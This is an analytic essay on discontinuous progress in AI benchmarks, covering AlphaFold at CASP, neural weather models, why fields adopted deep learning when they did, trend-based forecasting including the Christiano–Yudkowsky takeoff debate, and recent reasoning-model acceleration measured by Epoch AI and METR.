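Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. Every two years, entrants in the CASP contest predict the structures of proteins from their sequences. Laboratories have already worked out these structures but not yet released them, and independent assessors check the predictions. The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of the chain that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the right place, according to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*. A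 random model scores 20 to 30, and a score above about 50 usually means that the overall shape is right.

Much of the progress came from predicting which parts of a protein chain touch. If two positions touch, mutations at one tend to go with mutations at the other across related proteins. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that the precision of these predictions stayed at 20% or a little higher for many years. In 2016 it reached 47%, almost double the previous round, mainly because of statistical models that considered all pairs of positions at once. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may mutate together without touching, and such models can discount these indirect links.

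Deep networks raised precision to 70% in 2018. They treated the grid of all possible pairs as an image and needed fewer related sequences than the statistical models. The gains in 2016 and 2018 were about equal in percentage points, but the networks removed 43% of the wrong predictions in 2018, compared with a little under 30% removed in 2016. Some groups had already tried deep networks in 2016, so the method took about one round to mature.

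DeepMind first entered in 2018, with AlphaFold. Its network estimated the probabilities of various distances between each pair of positions, instead of only whether they touched. The program turned these probabilities into an energy function, which is lowest for the most likely shape, and adjusted the chain step by step to reduce the energy.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had also competed, measured the advance in a blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. He found that AlphaFold had made about 1.8 rounds' worth of progress in one round, based on the average pace from 2012 to 2016. Rounds are two years apart, so that is a jump of 1.6 years by AI Impacts' formula. The runner-up was almost exactly on the trend. AlQuraishi added that the advance from 2014 to 2016 had been about as large but had produced few headlines. As in Go, the size of the jump depends on the baseline. Scores had been nearly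 flat for the ten years before 2012, so the jump would be far larger if measured against that decade.

AlQuraishi also calculated that if AlphaFold's pace continued, predictions of overall shape might reach a mean score of about 85 in four years and count as solved. He saw no strong reason to expect that without new ideas. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in two years, roughly two years ahead of a trend that already included the 2018 jump. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* gives AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 as 92.4 over all targets. On the hardest ones, it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models scored below 60. According to *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, it produced the best model for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had done so for about a third.

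*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes AlphaFold 2 as the culmination of continuous progress. This description fits the method, which built on a decade of work on mutations, but understates how far ahead of its rivals the system was. Later results can't show whether progress became permanently faster. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports a small improvement from 2020 to 2022 and almost none by 2024, because many predictions already matched the laboratory structures as closely as experimental error allows.

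### Neural weather models from 2022

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of physics to calculate how it will change. These forecasts have improved so steadily that meteorologists speak of a "quiet revolution". By a common rule of thumb, the useful range of a forecast grows by about one day per decade.

Neural weather models learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next. Most predict a short step ahead and then use their own output as the next input, so errors build up in long forecasts. An early model, FourCastNet, was less accurate than the high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the usual benchmark. According to *FuXi* (2023), SwinRDM was the first to beat that forecast at five days, and Pangu-Weather beat it at seven. In December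 2022, *GraphCast* (2022) reported a model that beat the ECMWF forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

ECMWF's own researchers were more cautious. In *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023), they started Pangu-Weather and their conventional model from the same conditions and found comparable accuracy, including for extreme events. But Pangu-Weather's forecasts were too smooth, drifted further from reality at longer range, and predicted the intensity of tropical cyclones poorly. Smoothness can lower the average error, because a blurred storm adds less error than a sharp one in the wrong place.

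These results put the adoption date at 2022 but give little information about the size of the jump. GraphCast's 90% is the share of comparisons it won, which doesn't show how large its margins were. The earlier trend was so slow that half a day of extra range would equal five years of progress, and a full day would equal ten, enough for AI Impacts to count it as a discontinuity.

### Labelled data and computing cost

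The availability of labelled data explains the timing of the switch to deep learning best in image recognition, where ImageNet had supplied more than a million labelled photographs shortly before. It doesn't explain the timing in translation, which had millions of translated sentences years before neural systems overtook older ones, or in chess, where programs can generate unlimited positions. It is also a poor explanation for proteins, because AlQuraishi noted that new structures were not appearing at an increasing rate.

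In several fields, the older method supplied the labels used to train the neural networks. Conventional recognisers labelled the speech recordings, and Stockfish's search produced the values its network learned to predict. GraphCast learned from reanalysis data, reconstructions of past weather that combine old observations with a conventional forecasting model. These networks could hardly have come before a good older system. But such systems existed long before the networks did, so this dependence sets only the earliest date at which the networks could have appeared.

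Computing requirements are consistent with when the early fields adopted deep learning, but they don't explain why Go switched before chess. *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2012) credits graphics processors and better training algorithms with making much more powerful speech networks feasible than those of the 1990s. Stockfish's chess network needs far less computing than AlphaGo Zero and is small enough for an ordinary processor, yet it arrived almost three years later.

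### Replacing one part of a system

Being able to replace one component with a network and keep everything else the same should make it easier for a field to switch, but it does not by itself explain when speech recognition switched. The speech network of 2011 replaced only the Gaussian mixtures, and Dahl and colleagues trace such hybrids back to the late 1980s, about 20 years before the switch. By the mid-1990s, hybrids looked promising for large vocabularies, and some beat the standard systems by small margins. They did not take over then, partly because researchers struggled to train networks with more than two hidden layers well.

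Chess also doesn't fit this explanation, because Stockfish's evaluation was just as easy to swap out and the change came only in 2020. Image recognition doesn't fit either, because it was one of the first fields to switch even though AlexNet replaced every step from pixels to label.

Weather forecasting partly fits this pattern. The first neural models replaced the physics simulation but still relied on conventional systems to estimate the starting conditions. *FuXi Weather* (2024) describes a later system that also learned this step, from satellite data. That system gave useful forecasts further ahead than ECMWF's while using far fewer observations. Whether one part of a system could be replaced on its own seems to predict whether gains came in stages or all at once better than it predicts when they came. In speech recognition and protein prediction, researchers replaced components in stages,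 and the gains also came in stages.

### Pretraining and team size

The need for pretraining on unlabelled text explains why language understanding changed in 2018, but not when any other field did. AlexNet used only labelled images, and AlphaGo learned from games. Pretraining wasn't new in 2018 either, since Dahl and colleagues had already used unlabelled recordings to set the initial weights of their speech network. And it was not always enough. On the entailment test with only 2,500 training examples, the pretrained GPT got 56.0% right, worse than the 61.7% of an older network. BERT, which was also pretrained, got 70.1%.

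Team size could explain the timing in Go, where DeepMind's large team competed with programs written by one or two people, but it explains the timing in almost no other field. Three people built AlexNet, and the papers on GPT and BERT have four authors each. In protein prediction, a DeepMind group of about ten beat dozens of academic groups with perhaps a few hundred researchers between them.

AlQuraishi thought the academics' problem was organisation. They kept their methods secret until each CASP round ended, so ideas spread only every two years, and they had few professional software engineers. He believed that two academic groups together knew enough in 2018 to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold. This account fits proteins well but can't explain why image recognition, which university researchers transformed, adopted deep learning so early.

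None of the five explanations accounts for the whole order. Each field probably lacked something different, and some fields got what they lacked from fields that had already switched, so the adoption dates are not independent. By 2016, researchers were using residual networks, the design behind Microsoft's winning ImageNet entry of 2015, to predict protein contacts. GPT and BERT both used the Transformer, which researchers had developed for translation the year before.

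### Lining up the fields by adoption date

Because the switches were spread over 11 years, an average across fields can hide them. Suppose that in each of the eight fields the error rate falls by 0.1 halvings a year before adoption and by 0.5 from the adoption year on. With translation set at 2015 and chess at 2020, the average pace is:

| Calendar year | Fields that have switched | Average halvings per year |
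|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2011 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 2012–2014 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 2015–2017 | 4 | 0.30 |
| 2018–2019 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 2020–2021 | 7 | 0.45 |
| 2022 | 8 | 0.50 |

Progress in each field becomes five times as fast from one year to the next, but the average across fields rises gradually over more than a decade. An analyst who assumed a single break in 2012 and compared the eight years before 2012 with the eight years starting in 2012 would find an increase of 0.18 halvings a year, less than half the true change of 0.40. Counting years from each field's adoption date instead gives an average of 0.10 in every year before the switch and 0.50 in every year from then on.

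One-off jumps are even easier to miss. If each field also drops by an extra 0.5 halvings in its adoption year, about as much as image recognition did, the average across fields drops by only an extra 0.06 in 2012. With a typical scatter of 0.2 halvings in each field, the average of eight independent fields would vary by 0.07 by chance. If the fields are lined up by adoption date instead, the average jump is the full 0.5, about seven times that chance variation.

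Five of the real fields have enough earlier results to line up in this way, each in its own units:

| Field | Adoption year | Yearly pace before | Yearly pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech (halvings of error) | 2011 | 0.02 (2004–2011) | 0.24 (2011–2017) |
| Images (halvings of error) | 2012 | 0.13 (2010–2011) | 0.59 (2011–2017) |
| Go (stones) | 2015 | 0 (2012–2015) | 4.5 (2015–2016) |
| Protein contacts (halvings of wrong predictions) | 2018 | About 0.25 (2014–2016) | 0.41 (2016–2018) |
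| Chess (Elo points on CCRL, one processor) | 2020 | 40 (2006–2019) | 38 (2020) |

Progress was faster after adoption in four of the five fields, but it did not speed up in all of them after 2012. Over the next three years, Go programs were stuck at a four-stone handicap, chess ratings rose no faster than before, and protein contact prediction improved only slightly. If faster chips had sped up every field at once, progress in these three should have sped up along with progress in speech and images.

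The comparison somewhat favours deep learning because the record always improves in the adoption year, so later years are better evidence. Without 2012, the pace for images is almost the same, at 0.57 halvings a year. For Go and protein contacts, the table includes no progress after the jump, so it can't show whether the rate of progress changed or the record only jumped once.

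## Whether a change of method can be forecast from a trend

In speech recognition, image recognition and Go, progress sped up soon after researchers adopted deep learning, but nobody knew in advance when they would adopt it. A forecaster might try to predict when a new method will set a record, how much it will improve on the old one, or where the record will stand in ten or twenty years. The long-run forecast can be right even if the forecaster knows nothing about the next method. Yamashita extended his trend line for Go in 2011, before anyone had built a strong neural Go program, and he missed the date of superhuman play by only a year or two.

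### Trends made of successive methods

A new method usually brings quick gains at first and smaller ones later, then progress nearly stops until another method takes over. Go programs improved with hand-written rules, then with tree search, then with neural networks. A trend line drawn through several such cycles includes the gains from new methods arriving at their usual rate. Someone who extends only the latest flat stretch is in effect assuming that no new method will arrive.

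In a simple version of this argument, new methods arrive at an average rate of λ a year, and each eventually halves the error rate g times. The long-run trend is then:

halvings per year = λ · g

If a new method arrives every ten years and each one is worth two halvings, the average is 0.2 halvings a year. The forecaster has to assume that new methods will keep arriving about as often as before and be worth about as much, but doesn't need to know what they will be.

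Even if that assumption holds on average, a forecast for the next few years can be far off. If new methods appear at random, once every ten years on average, there is a 37% chance that none appears in the next ten years and a 26% chance that at least two do. The typical error, as a share of the expected gain, is 1/√(λH), where λ is the average number of new methods per year and H is the number of years ahead. This gives an error of 100% over ten years and 50% over forty. Real benchmark records are steadier because researchers also improve existing methods between the large changes.

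The assumption held only loosely in Go, even though the long-run trend worked well there. Programmers relied on hand-written rules for almost 40 years, but on tree search without neural networks for only about nine. Tree search also added about twice as many stones of strength as deep learning did before programs passed the best human players.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, fit the assumption much worse. Grace describes how the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose gradually from 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911. Physicists understood a theory from 1957 to rule out superconductors above about 30 K. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and by 1988 related materials had raised the record to about 125 K. Trusting the supposed limit or extending the earlier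 slope would each have given a bad forecast. New methods can also stop arriving. After the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on AlphaGo

In September 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued about how far to trust such trends. They disagreed about whether AI would transform the world gradually or in one abrupt step. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution. By 2021, AlphaGo had become one of the main test cases in the debate.

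Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) began with an essay in which Christiano had argued that before incredibly powerful AI there would be AI that is "merely very powerful". He reasoned that developers try to make their systems useful, so a slightly weaker system with almost as large an effect should come before one with a huge effect. Rising investment makes this more likely, because competing developers use up the easy improvements before any of them can gain a large lead. Christiano said that "it's easier to improve things that people haven't spent much money on". He attributed AlphaGo's advance to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had held the record.

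Yudkowsky replied that a system's technique can have precursors even when its performance does not. AlphaGo contained little that was new to AI, but in his view its technical precursors "wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". He compared it with the Wright brothers' aeroplane, whose prototypes were not machines that flew 80% slower. A small change in design sometimes makes an enormous difference to the result. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but grows if each leads to 1.001.

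He also doubted that investment would fill the gaps. He pointed out that companies were already spending billions on better software before AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with similar computing power was trying to build such a Go program. A field can therefore attract a lot of money while hardly anyone works on the approach that turns out to matter.

A few days later, in an exchange with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated how far ahead of the trend DeepMind had been. Starting from a trend of about one stone a year, he concluded that AlphaGo had beaten the best humans only slightly ahead of schedule. He first put DeepMind's stronger 2017 program five or six years ahead. (He called it AlphaZero, but the ratings he used were for AlphaGo Zero.) He then recalculated with DeepMind's Elo ratings, which put the program about 3,200 points above the 2012 level. At 200 points a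 year, that was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted something for extra hardware and for the tendency of self-play to exaggerate rating gaps. That left seven to nine years, but in a note added later he settled on ten, which is also AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity.

Yudkowsky worried about the choice of unit. He suspected that somebody had been able to "fiddle their hindsight until they found a hindsightful metric" on which AlphaGo looked predictable. Christiano answered that his Go graph "wasn't made with hindsight, that was from 2014". He had linked to Grace's survey, which came out in 2013.

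That is a good answer to the charge that someone drew the trend line afterwards. But a forecaster in 2015 would still have had to choose whether to extrapolate the three-decade trend or the much slower progress since 2012, which put AlphaGo's level more than a decade away. Christiano's estimate also roughly doubled during the conversation, largely because he switched from measuring skill in stones to measuring it in Elo, so Yudkowsky was right to worry about the metric.

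The history of Go programs supports part of each argument. Weaker neural programs, such as Facebook's, came before AlphaGo, but none raised the best score by much, so anyone who followed only that score would have had little warning of AlphaGo. Following the neural programs separately would have given more warning.

### Forecasting from a second trend

Christiano suggested a way to use such early signs. If there are several trend lines, he said, he would extend each one and "estimate crossover points". When a new method's line is steeper, the crossover point can show roughly when that method will take the record, even while its results are still far behind.

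Grace found that the first successful test of an intercontinental missile, in 1957, caused a large jump in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. The shortest time between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. No one could have predicted this from aircraft speeds, but rockets were improving faster than aircraft. A missile that coasts for most of its flight also needs a minimum speed to cross an ocean, which Grace estimates at about 70% of the speed the early missiles reached. Someone who followed rockets could therefore have predicted the approximate date of the jump and its minimum size.

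A range requirement can also make a jump larger by keeping a new method out of the record while it improves. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Aeroplanes didn't have the range for a non-stop crossing until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liners.

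Neural chess programs also improved without affecting the top ratings until they caught up with conventional programs, but there was too little early evidence for a confident forecast. Giraffe's 2015 rating was a single data point, which isn't enough to calculate a slope. On ImageNet, deep networks had no contest results before AlexNet.

Early success can also mislead forecasters. Neural speech recognisers were already competitive in the mid-1990s, but a forecaster who expected them to take over soon would have been about 15 years too early. Forecasting from the new method's own trend works best when that method has several results on the benchmark and is clearly improving faster than the old one. Go and chess had no equivalent of a missile's minimum speed, so the size of the gain was harder to predict than the date.

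### How earlier forecasts did

The following forecasts all date from before the results were known:

| Year | Forecast | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Conversational speech recognition good enough by 2012 (calculated, but rejected, by Moore) | Errors falling by 10% a year | Close to human transcribers in 2016–2017 |
| 2008 | A Go program as strong as a professional around 2040 (Hearn) | Faster chips alone | 2015–2016 |
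| 2011 | Superhuman Go in 2015 (Yamashita) | Trend up to 2011 | 2016 or 2017 |
| 2012 | Errors in conversational speech never below 20–50% (Moore) | An apparent floor | 8.0% on Switchboard in 2015 |
| 2012 | A 7-dan Go program by March 2014 (forum poll) | Votes after a rapid rise | January 2016 |
| 2014 | A program that beats the best Go players around 2024 (Coulom) | Expert judgement | 2016 or 2017 |
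| 2018 | Chess ratings levelling off near 3,600 within a few years (Felten) | Estimate of perfect play | 3,586 on the Swedish list in 2023 |
| 2018 | A mean score of about 85 for protein shape in 2022 (AlQuraishi) | AlphaFold's pace continuing | 2020 |

The two extrapolations from long trends, for speech and for Go, were somewhat too optimistic but closer than the forecasts that assumed a floor or a long delay. Hearn also extended a trend, but only the one for chips. The forum poll and AlQuraishi's calculation relied on short bursts of progress, and one predicted a milestone too early while the other predicted one too late.

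The trend in training compute that OpenAI measured from 2012 to 2018 soon proved far too steep. The error lay in the extrapolation itself, not in a mistaken floor. The trend covered only a few years and ended with an exceptional system.

Predictions of a limit are sometimes right. Felten's ceiling came from the game itself, because nobody can do better than perfect play, whereas the limits that Moore and Davis described applied only to the methods of their time.

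This list overrepresents striking successes and failures, because people are more likely to retell them than ordinary misses. Yamashita's forecast is well known partly because it came close, and others may have drawn trend lines for Go that nobody remembers.

Christiano and Yudkowsky's guesses had mixed results. When Christiano asked what he thought the chess record looked like, Yudkowsky said he had no strong opinion, but guessed that the slope rose a bit around Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, then flattened, then jumped with DeepMind's programs. The Swedish list doesn't fit that guess, because its largest jump came in 2008, long before neural programs were competitive.

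Christiano predicted that competition would erode Nvidia's markup on its chips and that its shares would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI. He admitted that he had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when Nvidia rose 70% and his other semiconductor shares rose 50%. Nvidia reported $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to July 2026. That makes it unlikely that competitors have taken over the market, though it doesn't measure Nvidia's markup.

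He also suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. His view is hard to score because it allowed almost any outcome. Christiano complained that anyone who claims events proved them right should have said beforehand what they expected.

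### Reasoning models and the 2024 acceleration

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, are a more recent change of method that allows another test. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to records in its capabilities index from December 2021 to December 2025, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break between them. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, almost 90% faster.

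The result was fairly stable when Epoch AI repeated the analysis on 2,000 resampled datasets. Two lines scored better than a single line in about 90% of them on AIC and about 80% on BIC. But Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, which could also describe a gradual acceleration.

The index did not exist in early 2024, but we can use its data to test how well an extrapolation from that time would have done. A line fitted to the nine records before o1-preview reaches 142.7 in November 2025, when the actual record was 154.0. It reaches 154 in spring 2027, about 16 months late. The delay is longer for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026 and to which Epoch AI gave a score of 167. The line reaches 167 in late 2028, more than two years late.

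New methods arriving at the usual rate are therefore not enough to explain progress after 2024. The earlier slope is also uncertain, because three of the nine records come from seven weeks around the start of 2022 and have scores with wide error ranges. Without them, the slope falls from 8.3 to 4.5 points a year, which would make the extrapolation even less accurate.

An index of many benchmarks can hide a change of method that improves results on only one of them, because a jump on one test has little effect on the average. Yudkowsky made a similar point about world economic output, which he called one of the smoothest measures he knew because it adds up so many smaller things. Averaging hides a change less well when it affects many benchmarks at once, as reasoning models did.

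### A small jump and a steeper slope

The fitted break is also a poor guide to the date of the new method. It falls five months before the first reasoning models were released, and even its 90% interval ends before then, in August 2024. One likely reason is that the lines had to meet at the break. If scores jumped in September, a fit that doesn't allow a jump can match them better by starting the steeper line earlier.

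A dating error may also have made progress seem to speed up too soon. The data behind the April break give Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 in May 2024. Newer data from Epoch AI separate two versions of the model, with scores of 127.2 in May and 132.7 in September. The earlier analysis may therefore have credited the May version with the September version's results.

In an April 2026 analysis that did allow for a jump, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models were improving about two to three times as fast as other models on the three measures where it found a break. Several other upward-bending curves also predicted the data well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

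In the newer index data, as in the invented series with both changes, the steeper slope eventually mattered more than the initial jump. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was 4.7 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace. Reasoning models have since improved more than twice as fast, so by September 2026 the two lines were about 20 points apart, and the initial jump accounted for less than a quarter of that gap.

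This comparison requires extending the line for other models by a year and a half. For simplicity, Epoch AI counted every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. There is no good record of what the leading companies could have achieved without reasoning, just as there is little record of how far hand-designed features could have improved after AlexNet, because hardly anyone kept working on them. The "reasoning" label also covers several changes that came at about the same time, including more computation while a model answers and more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts).

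The acceleration may not extend to all tasks. Epoch AI found it on three measures that rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

### Task length and newer readings

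METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January 2026 update, it estimated that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend in METR's earlier data and found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, starting in October 2024.

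The size of the acceleration depends on the baseline here too. Comparing successive record-setting models in the data that Epoch AI used gives these rates:

| Period | Models | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to March 2023 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9 seconds to 5.4 minutes | 198 days |
| March 2023 to September 2024 | GPT-4 to o1-preview | 5.4 to 22 minutes | 267 days |
| September 2024 to November 2025 | o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 minutes to 4.8 hours | 118 days |

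Progress after o1-preview was 2.3 times as fast as in the 18 months before it, but only 1.7 times as fast as between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Part of the acceleration looks like a recovery from a slow period, as with speech recognition and Go.

The last row also depends heavily on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon has a confidence interval of 1.8 to 20 hours. The low end would give a doubling time of 191 days, hardly faster than before GPT-4, while the high end would give 76 days. METR's later correction, in March 2026, is a smaller concern. It lowered some recent time horizons by up to 20%, which is about a month of progress if they double every 89 days.

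METR's tasks are becoming too easy to measure the best models. Globaia reports a time horizon of about 17 hours in April 2026 but notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. In a different kind of assessment, published in November 2026, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but warned that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

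Some forecasters expect the faster pace to be temporary, because companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly once it uses a large share of their computing power. Sceptics make the same catch-up argument about ImageNet. The data since 2024 are too recent to show whether the faster pace will last.

For now, the index is close to its new trend. The line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models released up to June 2026 predicts a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 was about six weeks ahead of the line. This was an easy test because the forecast reached less than three months ahead. The same line predicts 170.0 for 1 January 2027, with an interval of 166.2 to 176.4. The record is already above the bottom of that range, so unless Epoch AI revises its scores, the forecast can miss only if progress is fast enough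 to push the record above 176.4.
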